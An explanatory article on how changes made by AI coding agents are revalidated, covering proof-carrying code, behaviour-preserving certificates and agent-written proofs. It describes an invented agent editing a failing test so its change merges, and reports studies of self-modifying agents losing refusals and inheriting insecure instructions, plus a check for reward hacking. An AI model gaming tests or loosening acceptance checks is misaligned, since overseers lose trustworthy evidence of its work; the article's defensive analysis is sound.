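# Preservation evidence and revalidation after autonomous code changes

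## What preservation evidence is, and why passing tests is not enough

Preservation evidence accompanies a change to a program and lets a checker establish that a stated property of the program still holds. Engineers have always needed such evidence when modifying working software, because a change that fixes one thing often breaks another. AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that read files, run commands and edit code by themselves, have increased this need. They now make a large share of changes to software, and some can edit their own code and the tests people use to judge it.

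In an invented example, an agent is asked to speed up a date parser, a small function in a company's billing system that turns text such as "2026-03-04" into a date. The old parser looks up the length of each month. The agent's version cuts the text at fixed positions, checks that the month is between 1 and 12 and the day between 1 and 31, and counts forward from the start of the month. It runs eight times as fast and passes 41 of the parser's 42 tests. The remaining test inputs "2026-02-30" and passes only if the parser returns an error, but the new parser returns 2 March. The agent changes the test to make 2 March the correct answer. All 42 tests now pass, and the company's system merges the change because it automatically merges any change whose tests all pass.

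The old parser is the incumbent, and the new one is the candidate. "Merge if all tests pass" is the acceptance rule, which decides whether a candidate replaces the incumbent. The new parser no longer gives an error for 30 February. This is a regression, meaning something that worked in the incumbent but fails in the candidate.

The agent changed the product code and the tests but not the acceptance rule. A small change to the rule would have had the same effect. With the original test intact, the new parser passed 41 of 42 tests, or 97.6%, so a 95% threshold would have let it through. These three kinds of change do different damage. When only the product code changes, the tests still measure what they did before, so a failure is informative. After a test is edited, "42 of 42" no longer measures the same thing, and every later version of the parser is checked against the weaker test. Loosening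 the acceptance rule has a wider effect, because the rule also applies to code that nobody was considering when it was changed.

The edit may have been right. Perhaps the billing department wants 30 February to roll over into March, and the old test recorded somebody's mistake. The tests pass either way. Deciding whether the edit was right takes someone who knows what the old test protected and has the authority to give that up. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that improve themselves and their own means of improvement, argues that better task scores alone do not justify relaxing a requirement.

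### What a test shows and what a proof shows

A property is a precise statement of what a program must or must never do, such as "for every text that names no real calendar date, the parser returns an error." A specification is a set of properties. An obligation is a property that someone must re-establish before accepting a particular change. The calendar property is an obligation when the change is a new parser, but not when the change is a new company logo.

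A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. A pass shows that the program behaved as expected on that input, in that environment. Anything beyond that is inference. For the parser, text in the form year-month-day has eight digits, so that format alone allows 100 million inputs. If the Gregorian calendar is extended back to year 0, 3,652,425 of them are real dates. The new parser accepts all of these and another 67,575, all impossible dates such as 30 February or 31 April. A single test covered all the impossible dates in that group. A thousand inputs chosen at random from the 100 million would have about an even chance of including none of the 67,575.

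For a function this small, the colleague could run all 100 million inputs, which would be as good as a proof for that format. Testing every input is impossible once the parser accepts text of any length.

Let $f$ be the program, and let $P(x, f(x))$ mean that the output on input $x$ is acceptable. Passing $n$ tests establishes $P(x_i, f(x_i))$ for the chosen inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$. A proof, which is a chain of steps that each follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, can establish $P(x, f(x))$ for every $x$, given assumptions $A$.

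The value of the proof then depends on $P$ and $A$. Suppose the specification requires only that the parser return a date or an error and never crash. The new parser meets that requirement on every input, and someone could prove it, but it would still turn 30 February into 2 March. The assumptions matter as much, such as that the compiler translates the code faithfully or that the text arrives in the expected encoding. Pu and colleagues note that formal results generally cover the properties someone encoded, under the assumptions someone stated.

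A certificate is preservation evidence in a fixed format that a program, called the checker, can accept or reject. It may be a proof, a statistical test result or a structured record. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to be reliable: the checker, the specification, the compiler and the machine. It need not include whoever wrote a proof, because a sound checker rejects a bad proof regardless of its source. Proof-carrying code uses this idea. Tests also have a trusted base, which includes the expected answers, so the agent in the example changed the trusted base when it edited an expected answer. Its version of the 30 February test is a self-authored test, meaning one written or edited by the system whose changes it checks. In experiments, such tests have kept giving favourable results while independently measured performance fell.

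Even tests that nobody has tampered with miss many changes in behaviour. Pu and colleagues report results for TeSearch, a method that searches for compact test suites, on the coding agent mini-swe-agent. The repository's existing tests rejected 25.3% of the revisions that changed the program's behaviour. The suites that TeSearch found rejected 59.9%, and wrongly rejected 4.0% of the revisions that preserved behaviour. A change in behaviour need not be harmful, so these figures measure how well the tests detect changes, not how much damage the missed changes cause.

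When an agent rewrites a parser, a proof that the old parser had some property doesn't apply to the new one. The property may well still hold, but the proof is no longer a reason to believe it does. Revalidation means establishing the property again after a change has removed the grounds for the earlier conclusion. Rerunning the same tests is enough for some changes, but not for changes to the tests themselves.

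### Improvement and preservation

The parser's eightfold speed-up is real, and it is evidence of improvement because the candidate beats the incumbent at what somebody wanted better. Evidence of preservation concerns the properties nobody asked to change. Improvement is usually judged by a score or an average, so a gain in one place can offset a loss in another. But a claim of preservation is true only if every property it covers still holds, so one failure makes it false no matter how fast the parser is.

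*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) studied agents that carry lessons from one task to the next and found that failures to retain earlier abilities clustered in a few sequences of updates. Average performance could therefore rise while individual sequences degraded severely. Safeguards applied when accepting an update cut harmful commits from 12.4% to 6.2% but raised missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. Validation during selection agreed with later evaluation on unseen episodes only about 56% of the time, and with evidence that weak, stricter safeguards mostly replace harmful commits with missed improvements.

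Both outcomes can also occur in the same agent. *SEABench* (2026) compares agents that adapt over a sequence of tasks with agents that do not. In all but one combination of underlying model and adaptable component, the adapted agents completed more of the later tasks than the unadapted ones, but also had significantly more safety failures. The benchmark is designed to find such failures, so its counts are a poor estimate of how often they would occur in ordinary use.

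### Why the question is pressing

For most of the history of software, a person read each change before it went in and used memory and judgement to catch much of what the tests missed. This is becoming harder to sustain as AI models write more of the code. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026), which cites the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its 26 October filing to sell shares to the public. An earlier report, *Claude já escreve 80% do código da Anthropic e assusta a empresa* (Salvatico, 2026), said Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into production in May.

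Anthropic does not define "contribution", which could mean a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, or say what share of generated code ships without human revision. More relevant to review, according to Montoro's account, the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, and engineers increasingly "direct and review" instead of writing line by line. Someone who could just about read a day's code in 2024 would now need more than six weeks to read one day's output. Claude also takes part in automated evaluations, safety audits and code review, so the same family of models helps both build the product and check it.

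*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes recent agents that rewrite their own code and use executable tests to judge each version. One risk it lists is that a version may overfit its evaluator, meaning that it becomes good at passing those particular tests.

Measurements of how self-modification affects safety are discouraging. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examined changes that agents make to their own model, memory, tools and workflow. It found unintended or harmful outcomes from all four kinds of change, even in agents built on leading models.

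SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer, updates its own model by training on tasks built around its recent failures. After this self-training, its safety declined in most risk categories on RiOSWorld, a safety benchmark for computer use. The original agent refused harmful or biased instructions outright and avoided clicking on phishing sites, but the self-trained agent did neither. No attacker was involved. Designers of such agents typically choose an update procedure that maximises total performance across tasks, and a refusal adds nothing to that total.

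Memory alone can have a similar effect. Shao and colleagues had a different system, the coding agent SE-Agent, work through a set of programming problems for three rounds and summarize its strategies in notes. With the notes in its context, its refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the rate at which such requests succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The underlying model did not change, so comparing only the model weights would have shown no difference. On the tool path, agents created and reused tools with potential vulnerabilities in over 76% of cases and failed to reject malicious external tools nearly 93% of the time. These figures are levels rather than changes, so they do not show a decline as the model and memory results do.

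### Three levels of claim

The evidence a claim needs depends on how broad the claim is, and Pu and colleagues separate three levels. An update-level claim is about whether one accepted revision meets the requirements. For the date parser, one such requirement is that the new version still rejects 30 February, which can be checked by comparing the versions before and after the change under tests declared in advance.

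A successor-level claim is that the requirements continue to hold as later versions build on the accepted change. The evidence must show that later versions inherited and used the change, and someone must reassess the requirements in the resulting system. A series of acceptable updates is not evidence that the requirements still hold, because small losses can add up. Shao and colleagues measured the safety of a self-training model every ten steps for 200 steps and found a gradual, cumulative decline. An acceptance rule that allowed a loss of one percentage point at each of those twenty measurements would allow a total loss of twenty points.

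Inherited behavior can also persist after its cause is removed. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent modifies another and also its own procedure for making modifications. The experimenters planted tasks involving websites with self-signed security certificates. The modifying agent then added a standing instruction to skip certificate verification, and successor agents kept producing insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

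Testing only the final version could miss a violation that was introduced in one version and removed in a later one. Pu and colleagues therefore propose that a sequence of versions pass only if every mandatory requirement holds at each scheduled assessment. A disclosure of private data partway through fails the whole sequence, even if the first and last versions meet every requirement. This treats each requirement as an invariant, a property that must hold in every state a system can reach or, in this case, in every version of the system.

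A meta-improvement claim concerns a revision to the mechanism that produces later changes. Pu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. The agent could add a standing instruction to run tests before submitting, or change the rule that selects which past attempts it trains on. Or it could revise the procedure that devises such rules, replacing a simple adjustment based on failure counts with a search over several candidate rules. Only this last revision changes the improvement mechanism. In all three cases the acceptance criteria are fixed and come from outside the agent, which was not true for the agent with the date parser.

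To show that a revised mechanism is better, an experimenter has to run the old and new mechanisms from the same starting state with the same budget and compare what they produce. Pu and colleagues cite a review by Chen and colleagues in which only four of 26 studies claiming to improve an improvement procedure made this comparison.

Those comparisons can establish a gain in capability, but the literature offers much less evidence on whether constraints survive. Across six systems that reuse a revised mechanism, Pu and colleagues found more direct support for capability gains than for the joint, long-run preservation of behavioural constraints and effective human intervention. One of the six, MetaRSI, compares improvers from matched starting states and measures whether earlier capabilities survive, but its protections are described as part of the design. A revised mechanism could therefore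 become better at producing fast parsers and also more likely to edit failing tests, and most of the published measurements would detect only the improvement in speed.

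## Proof-carrying code: a proof that travels with the program

In proof-carrying code, the supplier of a program also supplies a proof that the program obeys a published policy. A small checker on the receiving machine validates the proof before the program runs. George Necula and Peter Lee developed the scheme at Carnegie Mellon University in 1996 and 1997, mainly for code that runs inside an operating system's kernel. The kernel controls the hardware and can read or overwrite any memory, so one bad instruction there can crash the machine or leak another program's data.

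Applications have good reasons to put code in the kernel. A monitoring program, for example, might want only one network packet in a thousand. Copying every packet to the program is slow, so operating systems let it install a packet filter, a short routine that the kernel runs on each packet to decide whether the program should receive it. The kernel's designers don't know who wrote the filter or how carefully it was written.

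### From policy to proof

The consumer runs code written by the producer. The consumer first publishes a safety policy. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996), the policy consists of a set of proof rules, a precondition, and a procedure that turns code into a logical formula. The precondition is what the consumer guarantees when it calls the code, such as a minimum packet length. A policy can also include a postcondition, which must hold when the code finishes.

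The formula is the verification condition. To define it, Necula and Lee imagine a processor that behaves like the real one but halts before any memory access that the policy forbids. A program is safe if it never gets stuck on this imaginary processor, and the verification condition is a formula whose truth guarantees that. The procedure works backwards from the last instruction, with one rule for each kind of instruction. For a program without loops, simplified versions of the main rules are:

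$$VC(\text{return}) = Post$$

$$VC(\text{read at } i;\ rest) = allowed(i) \wedge VC(rest)$$

$$VC(\text{if } c \text{ then } A \text{ else } B) = (c \Rightarrow VC(A)) \wedge (\neg c \Rightarrow VC(B))$$

Here $\wedge$ means "and", $\Rightarrow$ means "implies" and $\neg$ means "not". The producer must prove that for all inputs, $Pre \Rightarrow VC(program)$.

The producer computes this formula, proves it and attaches the proof to the program. The consumer recomputes the formula from the code it received and checks that the attached proof is a valid proof of exactly that formula. Necula stresses in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) that both sides compute the formula, the producer to have something to prove and the consumer to make sure the right thing was proved. After one successful check, the consumer can run the program any number of times without checking its memory accesses as they happen.

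The producer does most of the work. Finding a proof can take a long search or human help, and no algorithm succeeds for every safe program. Checking a proof only requires confirming that each step follows one of the rules. Necula and Lee's proof checker was about five pages of C, and they considered the algorithm simple enough for a programmer who distrusted their version to write another.

A careless or malicious producer therefore can't put the consumer at risk. If someone alters the code, the consumer computes a different verification condition, and the old proof will almost always fail to match it. If someone alters the proof, either a step breaks a rule or the proof ends in the wrong formula. If someone alters both and the check still succeeds, the new proof is valid for the new code, so the new code is safe. A digital signature shows who sent a program but not whether it is safe, since,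 as Necula and Lee point out, a sender can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one.

The consumer still has to trust its own side, including the procedure that computes the formula, the proof rules, the checker, and the match between the imaginary processor and the real one. Necula and Lee left the cache, timing and interrupts out of their processor model because a complete description would have been too complex to trust. An agent that could weaken the statement to be proved, or replace the checker, would bypass the scheme.

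### A filter that changes

This example uses a simpler policy than the one Necula and Lee used. A filter may read 4 bytes at offset $i$ of a packet only if $i \ge 0$ and $i + 4 \le n$, where $n$ is the packet's length in bytes. The kernel guarantees that $n \ge 64$, the minimum length of an Ethernet packet. The postcondition is "true", so the filter may return any answer.

The incumbent filter reads 4 bytes at offset 12, where the packet's type is recorded. Its verification condition is

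$$\forall n.\; n \ge 64 \Rightarrow (0 \le 12 \,\wedge\, 12 + 4 \le n).$$

The proof is short. Arithmetic gives $0 \le 12$ and $16 \le 64$, the precondition gives $64 \le n$, and so $16 \le n$.

Now an agent changes the filter to look at port numbers, which identify the applications at each end of a connection. They come after the packet's IP header, whose length varies, so the agent changes the offset from 12 to $14 + 4h$. Here $h$ is a 4-bit field that gives the header's length in units of 4 bytes. To keep the example to a single read, suppose the kernel passes $h$ to the filter along with the packet. The new condition is

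$$\forall n, h.\; (n \ge 64 \wedge 0 \le h \le 15) \Rightarrow (0 \le 14 + 4h \,\wedge\, 14 + 4h + 4 \le n).$$

If the agent attaches the old proof, the checker rejects it, because that proof ends in a statement about offset 12. Searching for a new proof won't help either, because the condition is false. At $h = 15$ the read starts at offset 74 and ends at byte 78. In a 64-byte packet, the filter would read kernel memory up to 14 bytes past the packet's end.

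Tests could easily miss this. Most internet traffic has $h = 5$, so the read ends at byte 38. Any value up to 11 is also safe because the read ends by byte 62. The filter goes wrong only when a packet has both an unusually long header and a short total length. Such packets almost never occur in ordinary traffic, but an attacker can create one.

The repair is a length check before the read. If $18 + 4h > n$, the filter rejects the packet and returns, and otherwise it reads as before. By the rule for branches, the condition becomes

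$$\forall n, h.\; (n \ge 64 \wedge 0 \le h \le 15) \Rightarrow \big[(18 + 4h > n \Rightarrow true) \,\wedge\, (18 + 4h \le n \Rightarrow (0 \le 14 + 4h \wedge 18 + 4h \le n))\big].$$

The first part holds trivially. In the second, $0 \le 14 + 4h$ follows from $h \ge 0$, and the filter has just checked that $18 + 4h \le n$. The new proof doesn't use the guarantee that packets have at least 64 bytes, so it would still hold if that guarantee changed, but the incumbent's proof might not. On a real processor, the new proof does need the upper limit on $h$, because a sum that grows too large wraps around to a small number.

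When a proof is out of reach, producers can often add a run-time check just before the operation in question, which makes the proof easy. Necula recommends doing this in well-chosen places, although the checks slow the program slightly. In this example, the check excludes no useful packets, because any packet that fails it is too short to contain both port numbers.

### The packet-filter experiment

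Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in assembly language for the DEC Alpha processor. They copied their policy from the BSD Packet Filter (BPF), the standard system for running filters in the kernel. A filter could read only the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forwards, so it always finishes. It also could not modify certain registers.

| Filter accepts | Instructions | Code with proof (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
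|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

IP, ARP and TCP are network protocols. The TCP filter computes its offset from the header length, similar to the agent's filter above. For filters like these, Necula and Lee reported that the proof was about three times the size of the code. Checking needed at most 25 kilobytes of working memory. Generating a proof took 5 to 10 seconds with a theorem prover they called a toy. The prover sometimes stopped until a programmer added another fact about arithmetic.

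They compared speeds on a recording of 200,000 packets from a busy university network. The filters with proofs ran about ten times as fast as the BPF versions and about 25% faster than versions protected by software fault isolation, which inserts a check before each risky memory access. In a later summary, Necula wrote that they were also twice as fast as versions in the safe subset of Modula-3, a high-level language.

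The 25% figure is the best measure of the proofs' benefit, because the fault-isolated filters were the same assembly code with checks added. The comparison isn't exact, since those filters could read anywhere in a 2,048-byte block around the packet. BPF was ten times slower largely because it interpreted each filter one instruction at a time. Modula-3 was slower partly because its type system couldn't express that packets are at least 64 bytes long, so the compiler kept bounds checks that a proof could have made unnecessary.

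The proof has to be checked only once. For the TCP filter, faster execution made up for the checking time after 1,200 packets compared with BPF, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and 28,000 compared with fault isolation. At the network's rate of about 1,000 packets a second, that is between about one second and half a minute.

None of the four filters contains a loop. A loop needs an invariant, a statement that is true on entry and stays true after each iteration. Without one, the backwards computation would never end. Necula and Lee tested one program with a loop, a 39-instruction checksum routine. It ran twice as fast as the operating system's own C version, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check. But they had to write the invariant by hand, which they saw as the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically for general assembly code. They also warned that proofs can grow exponentially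 with the length of a program, although none of theirs had.

Proofs in more recent work are much larger. Linux now runs programs in its kernel through eBPF, a successor to BPF, and a component called the verifier analyses each program without a proof from its author. The verifier rejects some safe programs because its approximations are too coarse. In *bpf*, a proposed set of changes to Linux, Sun (2025) has the verifier request a proof when it would otherwise reject a program. A solver outside the kernel finds the proof, and a checker inside the kernel validates it. The checker has about 5,000 lines of code, while such solvers have more than 500,000. With this change, 403 of 512 previously rejected programs passed. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took just under three seconds to check. The proposal makes the verifier more precise but no easier to trust,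 because the existing verifier stays in the trusted base.

*Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes a prototype closer to the original scheme, in which a program outside the kernel supplies the loop invariants and the kernel only checks them. When the proof search fails, the tool tries to determine whether there is a real counterexample, such as $h = 15$ with a 64-byte packet, or whether it merely failed to find an invariant. Only a counterexample shows that the program is unsafe. The prototype handles only a subset of eBPF programs so far.

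### A certificate for the change itself

Proof-carrying code checks each version of a program separately. The proof for the agent's filter shows that the filter is safe, but not whether it accepts the same packets as the one it replaced. When a change is supposed to preserve behaviour, the evidence has to cover both versions.

Si and Zhang (2026), in *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs*, built a system of this kind called CertiBlock. It cleans up programs in Scratch, a language children and hobbyists use to make games by snapping blocks together. A professional programmer can read and undo a bad change, but most Scratch authors can't. An optimizer that breaks a child's game without warning is therefore worse than having no optimizer.

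CertiBlock's optimizer proposes a change and attaches a certificate. The certificate names a rewrite family, which is a permitted kind of edit such as removing unused sounds, and includes a pointer to the edited place. It names a lens, which defines what counts as behaviour. The player lens covers what someone playing the game can observe, including the pictures, the sounds and whether the program ends. The certificate also contains SHA-256 digests of the files before and after the change. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes, and in practice no two different files share one.

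The checker then does the following:

1. It computes both digests from the actual files and compares them with those in the certificate.
2. It reads both programs in full.
3. It looks up the family and the lens in its own tables, and confirms that the family is valid under that lens.
4. It runs every obligation that its tables list for the family.

The checker accepts only if every step succeeds. A mismatched digest, an unknown family, an unproved obligation or a crash in the checker's code leads to rejection.

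The digests bind the certificate to exact bytes. This prevents an agent from obtaining approval for one version and installing another, provided that the system installing the file compares its digest with the approved one. Proof-carrying code instead binds the proof to the program by recomputing the verification condition from whatever code arrives. Reordering a few instructions may therefore leave the condition and its proof intact, whereas changing a single byte of a Scratch file invalidates a CertiBlock certificate.

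In every family, the checker must establish that the permitted edit is the only structural difference between the two programs. For a removal, the checker itself deletes the same blocks from the old program and requires the result to match the new program in everything that Scratch loads and runs. Because of this, Si and Zhang didn't have to foresee every way an optimizer might misbehave. The same rule would have caught the agent that rewrote the date parser, since editing a test is not part of making a parser faster.

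No field in the certificate can set the verdict, because the fields only determine which checks run and where. Suppose the optimizer deletes a sound that the game plays and labels the change "comment cleanup". The checker runs the obligations for comments, which require everything outside the comments to stay the same, and they fail because the sound is missing. If the optimizer labels the change "unused-asset cleanup" instead, the checker searches the program for uses of the sound and finds one. Adding a made-up field that says "accepted" would have no effect, because the checker doesn't read it.

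The certificate therefore contains very little evidence, and nearly all the reasoning happens in the checker, which makes the checker large. Necula and Lee's proof checker took five pages, whereas CertiBlock's has 9,921 lines of Python, of which 6,060 encode the obligations for its six families. Si and Zhang's central theorem states the conditions under which a program can skip writing a value that it soon overwrites. They proved it in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. But the theorem is about a mathematical model of Scratch, and no proof connects the model to the Python code.

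An independent audit found errors in that code. The checker had wrongly accepted eight changes, all in families that had passed their own test suites. In one case, the optimizer removed an unused costume (one of the images a character can wear). The character looked the same afterwards, but the number of every later costume dropped by one, and another character was displaying the costume number on screen. Si and Zhang fixed all eight errors. They then added a second, undeclared edit to each of a set of valid changes, and the checker rejected all 4,278 altered changes. That result supports the rule against extra differences, but it is little evidence about the kind of error the audit had found, in which the declared edit itself had an unnoticed effect.

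Si and Zhang got better evidence on that point by running the programs in the real Scratch software before and after each accepted change. They found no difference in behaviour, though they couldn't compare six cases because the original program didn't behave consistently enough. They also built a cruder optimizer that ignored Scratch's rules about when the screen is redrawn. Of the 79 removals it made in 300 public projects, 18 changed what the player saw, and the checker rejected all 18.

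The checker accepted at least one change in 283 of the 300 projects, typically in a few milliseconds. Most of the accepted changes were simple tidying, and only 17 projects had a removable write to a character's position or appearance. An agent's rewrite of a whole function would not belong to any of the six families, so the checker would reject it however good it was.

CertiBlock's guarantee that a change preserves behaviour also holds for a sequence of accepted changes. The optimizer supplies a digest for each intermediate version, and the checker tests each step against the program that the previous step actually produced. Si and Zhang define preservation to mean that the new program can do nothing observable that the old one couldn't, and they proved in Lean that this property still holds after any number of accepted steps. The longest sequence in their sample had seven.

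### Checking without running the computation again

Both schemes require the consumer to have the program and do some work on it. This is a problem when the work takes a lot of computation, or when the producer can't reveal the data involved. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes using succinct cryptographic proofs, which are short and quick to check even when the computation behind them was long.

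Gabbay's method translates a policy into polynomials that equal zero exactly when the policy holds. For example, $x = 3$ becomes $(x - 3)^2$. "And" becomes addition, so "$x = 3$ and $y = 5$" becomes $(x-3)^2 + (y-5)^2$, which is zero only if both parts are. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is zero when either factor is. The agent then produces a cryptographic proof that it knows values that make the whole expression zero, and can do so without revealing them. Its certificate contains this proof, an identifier for the policy, the proposed action, the public data, and the key and settings for checking the proof. The receiving system rejects the action if the check fails.

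A related technique proves that a given program ran correctly and produced a given output. In principle, a developer could use it to show that a ten-hour test run on one exact version of the code gave the reported results, so nobody would have to repeat the run, although the proof would not make the tests any better.

These certificates have a different trusted base from Necula and Lee's. They depend on cryptographic assumptions and on the compiler that turns the policy into polynomials, and there is a small probability that a false proof passes. Gabbay's paper is a proposal and leaves measuring the resources needed to produce such proofs to future work.

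### Safe filters that select the wrong packets

A certificate covers only the policy that the consumer wrote. The four bytes at offset $14 + 4h$ hold two port numbers, the sender's followed by the receiver's. Suppose the filter should select packets going to port 80, which web servers use, but the agent wrote it to compare the first two bytes instead of the last two. The filter would then select the servers' replies and miss the requests. Its length check and read are the same as in the correct filter, so the same argument proves it safe.

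The agent could also have repaired the filter by rejecting every packet with $h$ above 11. That version is provably safe, because the read ends no later than byte 62 and packets have at least 64 bytes. But it discards every packet with a long header, including complete ones that the application wanted.

A stronger postcondition would catch both mistakes. It could require the filter to accept a packet exactly when the packet is long enough and the two bytes at offset $16 + 4h$ equal 80. Necula and Lee's framework allows such postconditions, but for the packet filters they used "true". That was reasonable because a kernel needs protection from a bad filter but isn't affected by which packets an application receives. Someone reviewing an agent's change to a working filter does care which packets it selects, so they would have to write the stronger postcondition, which is nearly as long as the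 filter and can contain the same mistake.

Even a policy limited to safety takes a lot of work to write for a real system. Fink calls defining this policy a central design problem for eBPF, because it must cover every instruction, every kernel function a program can call and every resource the kernel manages, and must be updated as these change.

CertiBlock's player lens has a similar gap. Removing comments from a Scratch project changes nothing a player can observe, so the checker accepts the change even though the child who wrote the game loses the notes explaining how it works.

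## Proofs written and repaired by coding agents

Necula and Lee could ask for a proof with every packet filter because the filters were tiny. For larger programs, proofs used to take far too much work. The usual example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C. Its verification took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). With that much work involved, hardly any project could have required a new proof with each change. Coding agents have reduced the amount of work needed.

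Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports on a project with Theorem, a verification startup, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The two companies began with existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of random inputs to see whether any cause a crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they turned each test's expected outcome into the property that, for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote proofs of this property for 239 test programs, and Rocq (formerly Coq), a proof assistant like Lean, checked them.

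The proofs cover each program running as a single thread, with its libraries built in and a fixed amount of memory, on models of Linux and a RISC-V processor. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) lists multithreading, dynamic linking and incorrect hardware behavior among the risks the proofs don't cover. Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat. If it had to fix a library first, the proof applies only to the fixed version, not to copies already in use.

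The project took a few weeks, but comparing that with seL4's 20 person-years overstates what the agents achieved. The seL4 proof establishes that the kernel does what its specification requires, whereas Claude's proofs establish that programs don't crash. They could hold for a library that returns wrong answers, as long as no assertion in the test program checks those answers. The specifications also took almost no extra work, because people had already written the fuzz tests.

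The small teaching kernel xv6 is a closer match to seL4. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof, written with AI agents, that covers the kernel and the programs running on it. The proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq for 6,657 lines of C and assembly, or roughly 240 lines of proof per line of code. That is ten times seL4's ratio, partly because the proof deals with individual bytes of the compiled kernel.

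Agents also do well on theorems that someone else chose. In *RAIN*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a proof-writing agent on theorems sampled from two collections of Rocq projects. The agent proved 95.8% of one sample and 90.3% of the other. It also proved more than 90% of the theorems tested from a project published after the underlying model was released, so memorized proofs are unlikely to explain the result. An earlier system for seL4 proved 77% of theorems overall but only about 20% of those whose known proofs were longer than ten lines.

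In these tests, the program did not change while the agent looked for a proof. When someone changes a verified program, an agent may have to repair the proof as well.

### Repairing a verified compiler

*Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026) studies this kind of repair on Axon, a compiler that translates programs in a small language into ARM assembly code. The coding agent Claude Code wrote all of Axon in Lean, including the proofs, under human supervision.

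Axon's basic translation steps come with proofs that they are correct for every program. Its optimizations have no such proof, but each one attaches a certificate every time it runs, and a checker tests the certificate against 31 conditions. If the checker rejects the certificate, the compiler discards the optimized version and continues with the previous one. The parser, the printers that write programs out as text, and the processor model have neither proofs nor certificates.

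Suppose a program sets $x$ to 3 and then $y$ to $x + 1$, and an optimization replaces the second step with "set $y$ to 4". The certificate records that $x = 3$ just before that step, that $y$ has the same value in both programs just after it, and that the new step corresponds to the old one. The checker computes that $x + 1$ is 4 when $x$ is 3, and accepts the certificate. It would reject any certificate for an optimization that set $y$ to 5 instead.

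The checker itself has a proof. For all programs $p$ and $p'$ and every certificate $c$,

$$check(p, p', c) = accept \;\Rightarrow\; outcomes(p') \subseteq outcomes(p).$$

The proof shows that an accepted program can do only what the original could. CertiBlock's checker, which wrongly accepted eight changes, had no such proof about its own code.

Rinard then supervised a coding agent as it built ACDC, a system that tests Axon on random programs and assigns a repair agent to each problem it finds. Testing and repair alternated until new tests found no more problems.

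| Part of Axon | Random programs tested | Repairs | Repairs with proof updates | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor model and assembly printer | 12,800 | 5 | 1 | $19 |
| Optimizations and certificate checker | 13,956 | 14 | 8 | $149 |
| Parser and source printer | 31.8 million | 4 | 0 | $5 |

The agents repaired everything the tests found. The 23 repairs cost about $173 at the model's list prices, excluding some failed attempts.

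ACDC's tests often exposed defects in the unverified parts. In the first half hour, all 13.77 million programs that ACDC printed as text and read back in failed on their first line, because the printer declared each variable separately and the parser required a single declaration. Apparently, nobody had tested the two together before. To test the processor model, ACDC ran short instruction sequences on the model and on a real processor. These tests exposed a defect 82% of the time, often because the printer named the wrong register.

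One of these defects affected the proofs. The model compared decimal numbers by treating their bit patterns as whole numbers, which reverses the order of negative numbers. Axon's correctness proofs were valid, but they described a processor that sorts −2 above −1. The repair changed 21 lines of the model and printer and 24 lines of proof.

The problems in the second row of the table were certificates that the checker had rejected. Six of the 14 repairs changed an optimization. One of these optimizations had been assigning two variables to the same register, so one variable overwrote the other. The checker had rejected the optimization's output, so no user would have received a wrong program.

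The other eight repairs all changed the checker to accept more. For example, it had required information about both numbers in a division, although only the divisor can cause a divide-by-zero fault. The agent had to prove the theorem above again for each looser checker, whereas nothing limited how far someone could loosen the date parser's acceptance rule. The eight repairs added 113 lines to the checker and 551 lines to its specification and proof. They cost about $15 each on average, compared with $5 for a repair to an optimization. The most expensive, at $44, let the checker skip parts of a program that can never run, and the agent had to prove that it skips only those parts.

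The theorem rules out a checker that accepts what it should reject, but a checker that rejected everything would also satisfy it. All the faults that the tests found in the verified checker were unnecessary rejections.

#### Looking for reward hacking

A coding agent wrote the Axon compiler, the tests and the repairs, so Rinard looked for reward hacking, meaning code that passes the tests at hand without solving the general problem. During development, the agent had checked the compiler only against a small set of benchmark programs. After a few repairs, fresh random programs passed. If the agent had tailored the compiler to the benchmarks, new random programs should have kept exposing faults no matter how many the repair agents fixed. Most repairs touched separate pieces of code, as one would expect with isolated mistakes. Rinard also examined the code of every repair and found no evidence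 of reward hacking.

This evidence is good for the kinds of program that ACDC generates and weaker for other kinds. Eight half-hour rounds had passed without a rejection when a second generator, which scrambled the variables in the test programs, found a new rejection in its first round. A third generator found none. Axon's language is also small, and compilers are unusually well understood.

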